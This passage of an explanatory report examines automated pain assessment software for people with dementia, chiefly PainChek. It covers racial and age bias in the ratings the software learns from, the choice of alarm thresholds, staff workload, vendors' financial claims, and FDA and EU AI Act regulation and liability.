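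Body signals may be less dependable in dementia than facial expressions. The 35 people whose faces showed more pain had weaker automatic responses, such as sweating. In another study, 20 people with Alzheimer's disease perceived mildly painful electrical stimulation normally, but their bodies reacted less than those of healthy people. A device that relies on sweating and pulse could therefore underestimate their pain. The Montreal study of the NOL index did not include such patients.

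Parkinson's disease makes the facial muscles stiff and slow, so a person in severe pain may have an almost blank expression. Facial palsy weakens or paralyses the muscles, usually on one side. A stroke typically weakens the lower face on one side and spares the forehead. A patient with this weakness could still lower both brows, but their upper lip might rise only on the unaffected side. Software that averaged the two sides would halve the measured strength of that movement, and it might also mistake the permanent droop of the mouth for an expression.

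Taati and colleagues name stroke, Parkinson's disease and Bell's palsy, a common form of facial paralysis, as possible causes of misclassification, but their synthetic faces do not yet show any of these conditions. Several PainChek studies excluded patients with such conditions, so the app's published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it works for them, although they are common in the care homes that use it.

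Evidence is scarcer still for frontotemporal dementia, which often changes personality and emotion before it affects memory. Some people with it become apathetic and others restless or uninhibited. A checklist could miss pain in an apathetic resident and count restlessness caused by the disease as pain in another. Some people with intellectual disabilities show pain in ways that only those close to them recognise, such as going quiet, laughing or hitting themselves. No study appears to have measured how accurate facial pain software is for either group.

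Two Australian studies that Stanciu and colleagues summarise compared PainChek scores between groups of people with dementia. Among 479 care-home residents, the share with pain ranged from 54.6% to 78.6% depending on the type of dementia. The other study compared 6,340 immigrants with 11,297 people born in Australia. Pain was about equally common in both groups, and immigrants from non-English-speaking countries scored half a point higher on the 42-point scale. A difference this small makes a large cultural effect on scores unlikely. But neither study can show whether the app was equally accurate for every group, because a group might score higher if its members had more pain, showed it more openly or had more items ticked by mistake.

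### Observers who misjudge some patients

Most pain software learns from human ratings or uses them to set its cut-offs, so it can inherit the raters' biases. In *Seeing No Pain*, Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 635 participants, who saw computer-generated Black and white male faces change from neutral to full pain in small steps. At each step, participants said whether the face was in pain.

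Participants needed a stronger expression before they saw pain on a Black face than on a white one. Those with a larger gap between the two also tended to recommend less pain-relieving cream for Black faces than for white ones. In one experiment the faces differed only in skin tone, so facial structure could not explain that result. Participants recognised anger, fear and happiness equally readily on Black and white faces, so the problem was probably not just that expressions are harder to make out on darker skin.

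Black observers also see pain less readily on Black faces, according to *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment*, a meta-analysis of 40 experimental studies. In *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability*, medical students recognised pain more slowly on Black faces, rated it as less intense and were less likely to offer treatment. *Racial bias in perceptions of children's pain* (Summers, Pitts and Lloyd, 2023) found that adults, including schoolteachers, believed Black children aged four to six felt less pain than white children.

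Measurements of pain don't support such beliefs. *Racial and ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity*, a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, found that African Americans on average rate painful stimuli about half a standard deviation more painful than white Americans do.

The causes of the bias are less certain than its existence. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, attribute it to assumptions about status and hardship, with people who seem to have had harder lives assumed to feel less pain. A 2016 study linked it to false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people, but a 2024 replication failed, according to FORRT, a project that tracks attempts to repeat published research.

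Choosing raters from the patient's own ethnic group may not solve the problem. In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Chinese observers rated pain lower in East Asian faces than in other faces, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each face expressed pain.

The evidence about women is less consistent. *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (Dildine, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports that American medical providers underestimate women's pain, although women experience more pain in clinical settings. But the racial bias in judging faces is larger for men, which is why Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues used only male faces. A developer therefore cannot assume that raters' errors for Black women equal the sum of their errors for Black people and for women.

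How much of this bias enters a pain dataset probably depends on the raters' task. A nurse who chooses between a "mild" and a "moderate" grimace makes the kind of judgment the experiments tested, though she may also know the patient well. FACS coding, which records only movement, should leave less room for prejudice, but it may still be biased for older faces because wrinkles can look like movement. Lautenbacher and colleagues cite evidence that age has little effect on how people express pain but does affect how observers rate their expressions.

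### Equal accuracy with unequal missed pain

A developer can report the same overall accuracy for two groups while the software misses far more pain in one of them. Suppose an app assesses 1,000 residents from each group, and 300 in each are in pain:

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In pain, flagged | 240 | 150 |
| In pain, missed | 60 | 150 |
| Comfortable, flagged | 140 | 50 |
| Comfortable, not flagged | 560 | 650 |
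| **Overall accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |

The app is right about 800 residents in each group, but it misses 60 people in pain in group A and 150 in group B. Its sensitivity is therefore 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Software that often failed to register facial movements in group B would produce this pattern, because it would raise fewer alarms for that group, both correct and false.

Reporting sensitivity for each group would reveal the difference only if the reference standard were right. Suppose the standard is a nurse's scores, and she identifies everyone in pain in group A but in group B misses the same 150 people the app misses. The app would then appear to find everyone in pain in group B and to be 95% accurate there, so it would seem to serve best the group with the most untreated pain.

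Few validation studies provide even the simpler comparison. Asgarian and colleagues give separate results for people with and without dementia, and Lautenbacher and colleagues do so for two age groups, but both studies tested facial coding rather than pain detection. Atee and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender in the facial data from their 2022 PainChek study, but they compared the groups' scores rather than how often the app was wrong about each group.

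The main results of the London and American PainChek studies combine all the patients. Separate results for each group of patients would have been very imprecise. A group that made up a tenth of the 103 American residents would contain about ten people, and perhaps only a few of them would be in pain.

### Whether software can be fairer than people

The best argument for automation is that software can apply the same rule to every patient. It has no beliefs about who tolerates pain well, and developers can test it on thousands of faces and correct it much more easily than they could test and correct as many nurses. It could also detect signs of pain that human graders have missed in some groups.

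A study of knee X-rays provides strong evidence for this last possibility. Doctors usually grade the severity of knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, so some researchers had suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec trained a model to predict patients' pain reports directly from their X-rays.

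The team had data on 4,172 patients and set aside 1,295 for testing. In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The researchers then compared patients whose knees were equally damaged. When they measured damage by the doctors' grades, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of the original gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). When they used the model's score instead, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the score explained 43% (33% to 56%). The score also explained about twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grades did.

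Much of the unexplained pain was therefore associated with something visible in the knee that the grading system had missed. This could affect treatment, because doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement to patients whose X-rays look worse. If surgery required both severe pain and a severe X-ray score, using the model's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

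Stanford HAI's conclusion that AI can remove the bias from measuring knee pain is too strong. The model left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained. It accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the doctors' grades, so it is much better evidence about groups than about any one patient.

The model could improve on the doctors because the researchers trained it on what patients said. If they had trained it to reproduce the doctors' grades, it would have learned to overlook the same signs. Developers of software for nonverbal patients usually face this problem because they train on observers' ratings. If nurses underrate pain in Black residents with dementia, the residents cannot supply the reports that would reveal the error, and a model that reproduces the nurses' ratings perfectly will pass its validation study while repeating that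 error.

Developers could instead train a model on self-reports from people who can speak. This would avoid the observers' bias, but the model might still misjudge someone with Parkinson's disease or a paralysed face. Self-reports from people with early dementia or a recent mild stroke would be more relevant, though those who can still answer tend to be the least affected.

### Personal baselines and more varied data

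A personal baseline addresses differences between faces at rest. The model being tested in Saskatchewan compares a current picture of a person with a neutral picture of the same person and scores the difference. Deep wrinkles or a drooping mouth appear in both pictures, so they should have little effect on the score.

The model seems to work fairly well. Taati and colleagues tested it on real recordings of 95 older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia. It ranked a painful image above a painless one 79% of the time for people with dementia and 76% for the others. So even if landmarks are harder to place on the faces of people with dementia, their pain scores don't have to be less accurate. But the correct answers again came from expert coding of their faces, so the test doesn't show whether the model can detect pain that the face doesn't express.

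The neutral picture, like the resting face in the Iranian system, must be taken when the patient is comfortable, and staff would need a new one if another stroke changed Victor's face. Subtracting it removes the features that are always present in his face, but cannot restore a movement his muscles no longer make.

More varied training data has helped less. Taati and colleagues added pictures of their 2,895 invented older people to about 226,000 real images and retrained the model. Average precision, a measure that rewards correct alarms when pain is rare, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. For people with dementia it rose from 0.396 to 0.419, but the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell from 78.7% to 77.8%. These changes are small, and the drop in correct rankings affects the patients who most need the system. Still, the pictures cost less than $800, so other groups could afford to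 try the same approach.

The knee study gives a better reason to collect varied data. When the researchers removed all the Black patients from the training set, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included Black patients. But those patients provided their own pain reports as well as their X-rays. The invented faces only add variety to an expression that researchers asked for, often by listing standard signs such as a lowered brow. A model can learn from them to recognise a typical grimace on an 80-year-old Nigerian woman, but not how someone with an atypical expression looks when in pain.

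Lautenbacher and colleagues suggest software that learns each person's own pattern of expression. For a man with an intellectual disability who goes quiet when he hurts, this could be much more useful than training software on more strangers' faces. Someone would have to identify the moments when he was in pain to train it, and his relatives may be the only people who can.

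## Staff time, money and where the alarm is set

Suppose software that has learned Victor's own expressions estimates a 30% chance that he is in pain. Even if the estimate is right, a carer still has to decide whether 30% is enough to go to his room. That depends on how bad it would be to miss his pain compared with disturbing him for nothing. Victor, the carer and the home may weigh these differently.

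### The threshold rule

An alarm threshold is the probability above which a system tells staff to act. If the system raises an alarm for a patient whose probability of pain is p, the alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C(missed pain). Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed pain)]

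If missed pain counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If both count equally, it is 50%. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, also work out the weights from the threshold. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a manager who sets a pain alarm at 50% is treating an hour of untreated pain as no worse than a wasted visit, perhaps without realising it.

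Under either threshold, a carer would visit a resident with an 80% chance of pain but not one with a 5% chance. The thresholds differ for people like Victor. Of 100 residents with a 30% chance of pain, 30 are in pain. A carer would visit all 100 under the 10% threshold and none under the 50% threshold.

Missed pain mainly harms the resident. The harm from a false alarm depends on what staff do next. A visit takes a few minutes of a carer's time and may wake the resident, but an unnecessary opioid can leave him drowsy and constipated. Victor might therefore want a low threshold for a visit and a much higher one for a strong drug.

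*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces threshold rules in medicine to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). The earlier paper derives one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without further tests. For pain, the equivalent of a test is usually a carer looking for a cause, and an alarm that leads straight to a drug skips that step.

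The rule also assumes that the probability is right. Dominitz and Manski show that a threshold that works well with a correct model may work badly with a flawed one. If software gives people with Parkinson's disease an 8% chance of pain when the true figure is 30%, a 10% threshold will miss all those who are in pain, even if the home gives great weight to missed pain.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a home makes 100 checks, 20 of them on residents in pain, with a device that has 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The device raises 16 true alarms and 24 false ones, and misses four residents in pain. Whether that is a good result depends on the relative costs. The table counts each false alarm as 1 and compares the device with two simpler policies:

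| Policy | Missed pain counts as 1 | Missed pain counts as 9 | Missed pain counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 20 | 180 | 400 |
| Follow the device | 28 | 60 | 104 |
| Raise an alarm at every check | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Using the device is the best of the three policies only if missed pain is between 1.5 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The home would do better to ignore the device if the ratio is lower, and to visit everyone if it is higher. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any test with these two alternatives, because sensitivity and specificity alone cannot show whether the test is worth using.

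Lowering the threshold detects more pain but causes more false alarms. If sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 40%, the device detects 19 of the 20 residents in pain but raises 48 false alarms. That is eight more false alarms for each of the three extra residents detected, which is worthwhile if a missed case of pain counts nine times as much as a false alarm, but not if it counts five times as much.

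Staff also need time to respond to the alarms. If a home with 100 residents checks each of them twice a day with the original device, staff will get 80 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they will spend over 13 hours a day responding, and eight of those hours will be with residents who are comfortable. Bedroom cameras that reassessed each resident every hour would, at the same error rates, raise an alarm every 90 seconds on average.

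Staff who hear mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If carers ignored half of the original 40 alarms at random, about eight of the 20 residents in pain would get help. A higher threshold, with 65% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would produce only 21 alarms, 13 of them true. If carers answered all 21, five more residents would get help, so a higher threshold can benefit residents too.

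But they benefit only because the home has too few carers to answer 40 alarms. With enough staff, the lower threshold would help 16 residents instead of 13. A threshold chosen to suit a short-staffed home makes the shortage harder to see, because a relative who learns there was no alarm may assume the resident was comfortable.

Developers could make the choice visible by publishing results for several cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for software that helps decide which donated kidneys to offer outside the usual order, applying the same threshold rule at seven ratios from 0.1 to 9. With a similar table for pain alarms, a care home and its residents' families could discuss how many wasted visits they would accept to find one more person in pain.

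### Cut-offs that hide the choice

PainChek gives a points score rather than a probability, and its developers set the cut-offs to match the Abbey scale's categories without starting from the consequences of each kind of error. Babicova and colleagues describe the app as a screening tool that guides later treatment decisions. That use would usually favour a low cut-off, since someone reassesses the patient before treating.

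In the London hospitals, however, the app indicated pain at rest only about a third as often as the Abbey scale. On a 30-bed ward with similar patients, staff would have to follow up about four patients if they used the app and 13 if they used the Abbey scale. This difference probably affects their workload more than the time it takes to fill in either form. The choice of tool also affects how much possible pain they investigate.

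### What staff hope for and fear

In a German survey published in 2020, 102 doctors and nurses from an anaesthesiology department in Ulm watched a video about automated pain recognition. Half said they would use it, about a third said they might, and 17.6% said they would not. They expected it to help most by avoiding both too much and too little pain relief in patients who have difficulty communicating. Patients need this too. However, the respondents were judging a promised device that none of them had used.

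Most staff surveyed would accept a device that was right at least 80% of the time. In the example above, a device that never raised an alarm would meet that standard, because 80 of the 100 residents were comfortable. Some staff also wanted the device to be reliable and easy to use, and one suggestion was an automatic alert for pain above 5 on a ten-point scale. That alert would miss patients with pain of 4 or 5, which clinicians often consider worth treating. The only reason staff gave for declining the survey was their workload.

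Nurses have similar hopes for AI in general. In *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses*, which combines several surveys, an average of 85.9% expected AI and robots to reduce their workload, and 28.3% expected robots to replace nurses. Jordanian nurses interviewed for *Application of artificial intelligence in nursing practice* hoped for less paperwork but worried about losing parts of their role and about how others would handle patient data.

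### Minutes saved and minutes added

NHS England says paper pain scales are little used in care homes partly because they are labour-intensive. Sampson and colleagues say PainChek takes one minute to complete and PAINAD takes two, so the app may be slightly quicker for an experienced user.

New users take longer than the three minutes usually quoted for a video assessment. In *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia*, 19 Portuguese care workers tried the app on a fictional resident after two two-hour training sessions. A video assessment typically took them 5.6 minutes, though they had to think aloud as they worked, which probably slowed them down. More worryingly, only eight of the 19 managed to start an assessment, save it and leave it for later. Care workers are often called away, and an unsaved assessment has to be done again.

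Whether the app saves time also depends on what staff did before. According to TSA's *Scottish care professionals report positive perceptions of PainChek® for dementia pain assessment* (2026), the Scottish care regulator found no documented baseline pain assessments in 21 services before they adopted PainChek. Staff then completed over 10,000 in six months. At three minutes each, that is about 500 hours of new work, or just under an hour a week per service. At the Portuguese pace, it would be closer to two hours. This seems a small amount of extra work for assessing pain at all, but it doesn't include the time needed to find a cause, call a doctor or give treatment.

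Staff in the survey by Nyangu and colleagues were mostly positive about the app, but over half were neutral on whether its benefits outweighed its cost. Some may also have held back criticism because, although the survey was anonymous, the invitations came from the evaluation's leader or from the care regulator, which had tested the app.

### Whether software excuses thinner staffing

The Sunday Times' *Inside the AI care home* (2024) asks whether such technology is "a dangerous shortcut to cutting staff numbers". The two homes it describes as using PainChek are expensive, with fees from £1,650 a week at one and care packages from £3,000 a week at the other, so they can probably afford software as well as carers. A home that struggles to fill its shifts has a stronger reason to use the software in place of carers.

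PainChek's *Reducing Residential Discharges* argues that homes should let the wider care team assess pain, because senior staff and clinicians do it too rarely. This could help residents, since the carer who washes Victor every morning is well placed to see him wince. It could also help a home justify having fewer nurses on duty. The carer would then have a pain score but nobody nearby who could examine Victor's shoulder or change his prescription. A home that adopts the software could guard against this by reporting nursing hours alongside pain scores.

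Supporters can reply that untreated pain also creates work. A resident in pain may shout, refuse washing or hit out, and may then need two carers instead of one. The 2011 Norwegian trial supports this reply, since agitation fell when doctors treated pain systematically. If a three-minute assessment prevents an hour of distress, both the resident and the carers benefit.

### A measure of pain that is also a measure of trouble

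Hoti and colleagues used their 2,125,022 PainChek assessments to look for a link between pain and carers' work. They added up the 11 items that burden carers to get a "caregiver burden score", which rose steadily with the pain score.

The 11 items were almost bound to correlate with the pain score, because they are part of it. Even if all 42 items varied equally and were unrelated to one another, the sum of any 11 would have a correlation of about 0.51 with the total. A resident with all 11 and no other sign scores 11, at the top of the "mild pain" band. Closing his eyes during the facial scan would raise his score to 12, which is classed as "moderate pain".

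Hoti and colleagues acknowledge this "shared measurement structure" and conclude that the results show symptoms occurring together, not independent predictors of pain or burden. The number of assessments makes the estimates precise but does not separate the two scores. The researchers did not ask any carers how burdened they felt. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with PainChek, which controls access to the data.

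The result for pacing or wandering is less circular. This behaviour adds a point to the pain score, but residents who showed it were no more likely to have moderate or severe pain after adjustment for the other behaviours, so they must have tended to show fewer of the app's other signs. Hoti and colleagues suggest that wandering often has causes other than pain, and cite earlier work in which residents with severe pain wandered less.

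A better test would compare the 11 behaviours with a pain score built only from the other 31 items, and compare carers' workload with their own answers to an established questionnaire. Even that would not show which came first, and fear could produce both a grimace and resistance to washing.

The overlap matters because it affects whose pain staff notice. Two residents might have equally painful hips, but one screams, hits out and stays awake all night, while the other lies still and stops eating. The app has items for withdrawal and prolonged resting, but the first resident will probably score much higher. Carers also have more to gain from treating her, because calming her makes their shifts easier. Treating the quiet resident would not, although he needs relief just as much.

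A home could look for such residents by checking people who have painful conditions but low scores, as well as those who disturb others. The extra checks would add to carers' work without making the home calmer, so managers would probably have to require them.

### The financial case for care homes

Casson's *The Immediate Financial Impact of Using PainChek* makes the financial case for the app to care home owners. His April 2026 results compare the six months before and after adoption at three providers with more than 1,100 residents in England and Scotland. *New research reveals PainChek AI-powered pain assessment delivers measurable financial returns*, an article by Care England, which represents care providers, reports that revenue can rise by up to 2%, mainly because fewer residents leave.

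For a typical group with 100 beds and £5.5 million in annual revenue, 2% of revenue is £110,000. PainChek costs 10p per bed per day, or £3,650 a year for the group. The vendor tells finance directors and boards that these figures make pain assessment a "revenue-protection mechanism".

The £110,000 is roughly what the group would earn from two more occupied beds for a year. Occupancy can easily change by that much when a nearby home closes or a local authority sends more people. The £110,000 is also revenue rather than profit, since the home has to feed and care for those residents. The £3,650 covers only the subscription. A weekly three-minute assessment of each resident would take about 230 hours of staff time a year, adding around £3,000 at £13 an hour.

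Care England lists reductions of "up to" 50% in hospital admissions, 48% in falls and 64% in discharges due to unmet needs. "Up to" probably means the best result among the providers. PainChek's *Healthier in aged care* reports a reduction in discharges of just over 30% in another group. Neither account mentions comparison homes, and the periods before and after adoption cover different seasons. If the earlier period included winter and the later one summer, hospital admissions might have fallen anyway. Homes may also have adopted the app after an unusually bad period, or improved their training at the same time.

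The vendor's most striking figure is a rise in average length of stay from 356 to 917 days in one sample. If this figure comes from the same six-month follow-up, the app cannot have caused most of the increase. A resident who left after 917 days, within six months of the app's introduction, had already lived there for about two years without it. The average may have risen simply because different residents left.

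Care England's list of benefits also doesn't include less pain. This fits Casson's stated purpose of measuring direct cash benefits, and it makes the report better evidence of what providers want than of what residents get. Many residents would also prefer to stay in their current home, because a move can be frightening for someone with dementia. But a resident whose home cannot meet his needs might be better off elsewhere, and the home loses income if he goes.

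Hospitals have the opposite financial interest. PainChek warns them that poorly managed pain can lengthen stays and add to costs. The Australian hospital trial of the app has length of stay as its primary outcome and compares patients with those on the same two wards a year earlier, according to its entry in the ANZCTR trial registry. Good pain relief could plausibly keep people in a care home longer and get them out of hospital sooner, but length of stay doesn't show whether they were in less pain in either place.

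Other estimates of the return vary widely. Casson's figures imply about £30 of revenue for each £1 spent on subscriptions. Stockhead's *PainChek shows major clinical and cost benefits in Scottish aged care trial* gives a return of 10 to 1 for Scotland's health system and a saving of about £66 million over five years. However, Nyangu and colleagues found too little data in the Scottish evaluation to establish cost-effectiveness. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, projects benefits of 1,446 times the cost. That figure includes the value of better health for people with dementia, which matters most to residents but does not appear in a home's accounts.

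### When a record of pain brings in money

Some payment systems have given homes a direct financial reason to record care needs. Australia formerly paid homes through the Aged Care Funding Instrument, under which providers appraised their own residents. The part of the subsidy for complex health care covered pain treatments, help with medicines and other care. Spending on this part grew faster than the government had expected, and the Centre for the Health Economy at Macquarie University identifies that growth as the main reason for cuts of nearly A$1.2 billion over four years in the 2016–17 budget.

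Homes may have exaggerated, but the growth could also have occurred because residents became frailer or because staff began to record and treat pain they had previously missed. The government could not rely on the providers' appraisals alone, and the Department of Health and Aged Care was still reporting on its checks of them in 2021–22.

A payment for recorded pain lowers the provider's cost of a false alarm. If the payment exceeds the cost of the extra care, a false alarm becomes profitable, and under the threshold rule the provider's best threshold falls to zero. The resident's best threshold stays above zero, because a false alarm may lead to treatment he doesn't need. The provider has the opposite incentive if inspectors or families treat a high rate of recorded pain as a sign of bad care. Homes may also have legal reasons to keep a record, regardless of payment.

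Automation could limit such distortions, because a carer under pressure to produce high scores cannot easily change which facial movements the software detects. But in PainChek, the checklist items a carer ticks can add up to a "severe" score without any facial signs. A funder that based payments on these scores would need to check the carer's answers as carefully as it once checked paper forms.

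Australia has since separated the two roles. According to the consultancy HCPA, assessors contracted by the government now place each permanent resident in one of 13 funding classes. Homes therefore have less to gain from exaggerating a resident's needs, but they may also have less financial reason to look for unnoticed pain.

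## Regulation, liability and consent

The law may give a home reason to look for unnoticed pain even when funding gives it little. Regulators decide what vendors may claim for their software, inspectors check whether homes treat pain, and courts can make staff or companies pay for harm. These protections mostly depend on someone noticing that something went wrong, and residents like Victor cannot complain.

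### The FDA's new device class

No comparable device was on the American market when PainChek applied, so the FDA reviewed the app under its De Novo procedure for new kinds of device and placed it in Class II, the middle of three risk levels. The order, which the agency corrected on 15 October 2025, covers non-verbal nursing home residents diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia. The intended users are trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, clinical psychologists, and physical and occupational therapists, but not relatives.

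The broader device class covers software that combines several kinds of clinical information to indicate the current pain of conscious adults who cannot communicate it. It excludes babies and unconscious intensive care patients. Devices in the class are available only on prescription and only for "adjunctive use", which means staff should weigh the score with everything else they know about the patient.

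Australia permits wider claims than the United States. *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025), issued by the TGA, Australia's medicines and devices regulator, allows the company to advertise the adult app to carers as well as professionals. The advertisements may also mention other healthcare settings and people with "other communication disorders". A resident with aphasia but no dementia would fit the Australian wording but not the American one.

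The FDA lists two sources of error: the device may fail or analyse the patient incorrectly, or the user may make a mistake or misread the result. Either can produce a falsely high score that leads to inappropriate treatment, or a falsely low one that leaves pain untreated. To limit these risks, manufacturers must meet four special controls:

1. They must test the device on the intended patients under the expected conditions of use, and report its accuracy and test-retest reliability against a relevant clinical reference standard.
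2. They must verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards, and document the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs in detail.
3. They must show that the intended users can operate the device and interpret its output correctly in the intended setting after reading only the instructions.
4. They must describe on the label how they tested the device, the results, who took part, and whose data they used to develop the algorithm. The label must also identify groups for whom the device may work less well or has not been validated, explain the risks of misreading a score, and warn that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

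The usability test is demanding. After four hours of training, fewer than half of the Portuguese care workers who tried PainChek could save an unfinished assessment and return to it.

The order sets no minimum accuracy. Manufacturers don't have to show that patients get more pain relief or fewer unnecessary drugs. They also don't have to show that the device works equally well for every group, as long as they disclose the known gaps. The reference standard can be an observer's score, as it was in the American validation study.

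There is a reasonable case for approving automated pain assessment tools without proof that they benefit patients. Regulators don't ask thermometer makers to prove that taking a temperature improves patients' health, and nobody had to prove that the Abbey scale relieves pain before nurses could use it. But a thermometer can be checked against a known temperature. Pain has no equivalent check, so a trial of whether patients benefit would be much more informative.

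Later vendors will have an easier path. Before selling a similar product, they must notify the FDA, show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and meet the same controls. If the FDA accepted PainChek as the reference standard for a rival product, errors in the Abbey scale could pass into that product through PainChek's cut-offs.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device on sale may have caused. An opioid overdose after a falsely high pain score could trigger such a report, but missed pain probably would not, because it may go unnoticed.

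### European device rules and the AI Act

The European Union regulates this software under its medical device rules and may also regulate it under the AI Act. The device rules have four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves, but need an outside body to certify devices in higher classes.

PainChek's *Legal and Regulatory Information* lists the adult app as Class I. Rule 11 of the current device regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, which seems to include software that produces a pain score. The app may be covered by a transition period for older devices. This period ends in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the risk class, according to the European Commission's proposal to revise the device rules.

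The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Pain software could count as high-risk in three ways:

| Route | When it applies | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | The device needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| Emotion recognition | The software infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | 2 December 2027 |
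| Biometric categorisation | The software infers a sensitive characteristic, such as health, from biometric data and sorts people by it | 2 December 2027 |

These dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027 for the medical device route and on 2 August 2026 for the other two. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

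As a Class I device, PainChek probably falls outside the first route. If it moved to Class IIa, it would fall within it.

Even then, the new duties might not apply to the existing app. Under the 2026 regulation, they apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Otherwise, the vendor can keep selling the same model to new customers. This spares companies from recertifying products that work, but it also gives them a reason to leave flawed software unchanged. Retraining a model that misses pain in people with Parkinson's disease might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

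The regulation does make it easier to look for such flaws. Vendors and care providers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Outside the high-risk category, however, the regulation allows this work but does not require it.

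The rules may change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

### Whether pain counts as an emotion

According to *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* on ai-act-law.eu, emotion recognition under the EU AI Act "does not include physical states, such as pain or fatigue". The IASP, however, defines pain as a "sensory and emotional experience", so software that infers pain from a face would seem to infer something partly emotional.

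The exclusion makes sense for a camera that detects drowsy drivers, but it is harder to justify scientifically for pain. Facial pain software has all the problems that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give as reasons for distrusting emotion recognition: expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person, and the systems are unreliable and do not generalise well.

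A vendor can therefore sell software that scores pain from faces without meeting the Act's requirements for emotion recognition, which include a duty on those who use such systems to inform the people exposed to them. Medical device rules fill part of this gap for medical apps, but they would not cover an employer who used cameras to see which warehouse workers were in pain. The Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work, but if pain is a physical state, that ban would not apply either, though data protection law still would.

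A recital guides courts in interpreting a law but cannot override its articles. Some systems also blur the distinction between measuring pain and recognizing emotion. The Iranian recovery-room system is meant to measure pain, but it classifies the patient's emotion as happy or angry and uses the result to adjust the pain score.

Pain software might still be high-risk as biometric categorisation. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that infers patients' health from their gait and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. An app that infers pain from a face and sorts residents into "mild" or "severe" looks similar. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places "purely physical states such as pain or fatigue" outside the high-risk area for biometrics as a whole. A vendor could reasonably rely on that reading,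 though a regulator could cite the gait example against it.

### What American nursing homes have to do

Federal rules require American nursing homes to provide pain management to residents who need it, in line with professional standards and the resident's goals and preferences. State inspectors enforce the requirement by reading records, observing residents and interviewing staff. Homes must also regularly complete a federal assessment called the Minimum Data Set. If a resident cannot answer its questions about pain, staff look for sounds, words, facial expressions and protective movements that suggest pain.

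PainChek advertises that its app supports compliance with this assessment and that American providers can claim payment for using it to monitor some kinds of pain. A home can meet the federal rules without the app, but the dated scores give it a record to show inspectors. Inspectors can also use that record to ask what the staff did after each score.

Public ratings have put less pressure on nursing homes to relieve pain in people like Victor. Until 2019, the federal website for comparing homes showed the share of long-stay residents with moderate to severe pain. The measure used self-reports, so it left out residents who could not report their pain. The government then dropped it, partly out of concern that it encouraged opioid prescribing.

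### A high score that staff ignored

In an American negligence case, the patient's side generally has to show that care fell below the accepted professional standard and that this caused harm. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence as well as their own failures, such as unsafe staffing. No published court decision appears to have dealt with pain-scoring software, so how courts would treat it has to be inferred from general legal principles and older cases about pain.

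Suppose Victor lives in an American nursing home and has a broken hip that nobody has noticed. A carer assesses him with PainChek, which gives a score of 17 ("severe"), but nobody examines him for two days. The carer did her job if she reported the score. The nurse may be liable for failing to examine him, and the doctor may be liable if the nurse passed on the score and the doctor did nothing. The home may be liable if it had too few nurses or sent alerts to an inbox that nobody read. The manufacturer probably would not be liable unless the app failed to deliver the score.

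PainChek advertises that time-stamped results flow into a home's medication and health records in real time. Those records would help the carer prove that she acted, and make it hard for the nurse to argue that she could not have known. The nurse's lawyer could point out that the Abbey rater confirmed fewer than four in ten "severe" results in the American study. This would weaken the claim that the score of 17 proved severe pain, but would not excuse the nurse for failing to look at the resident.

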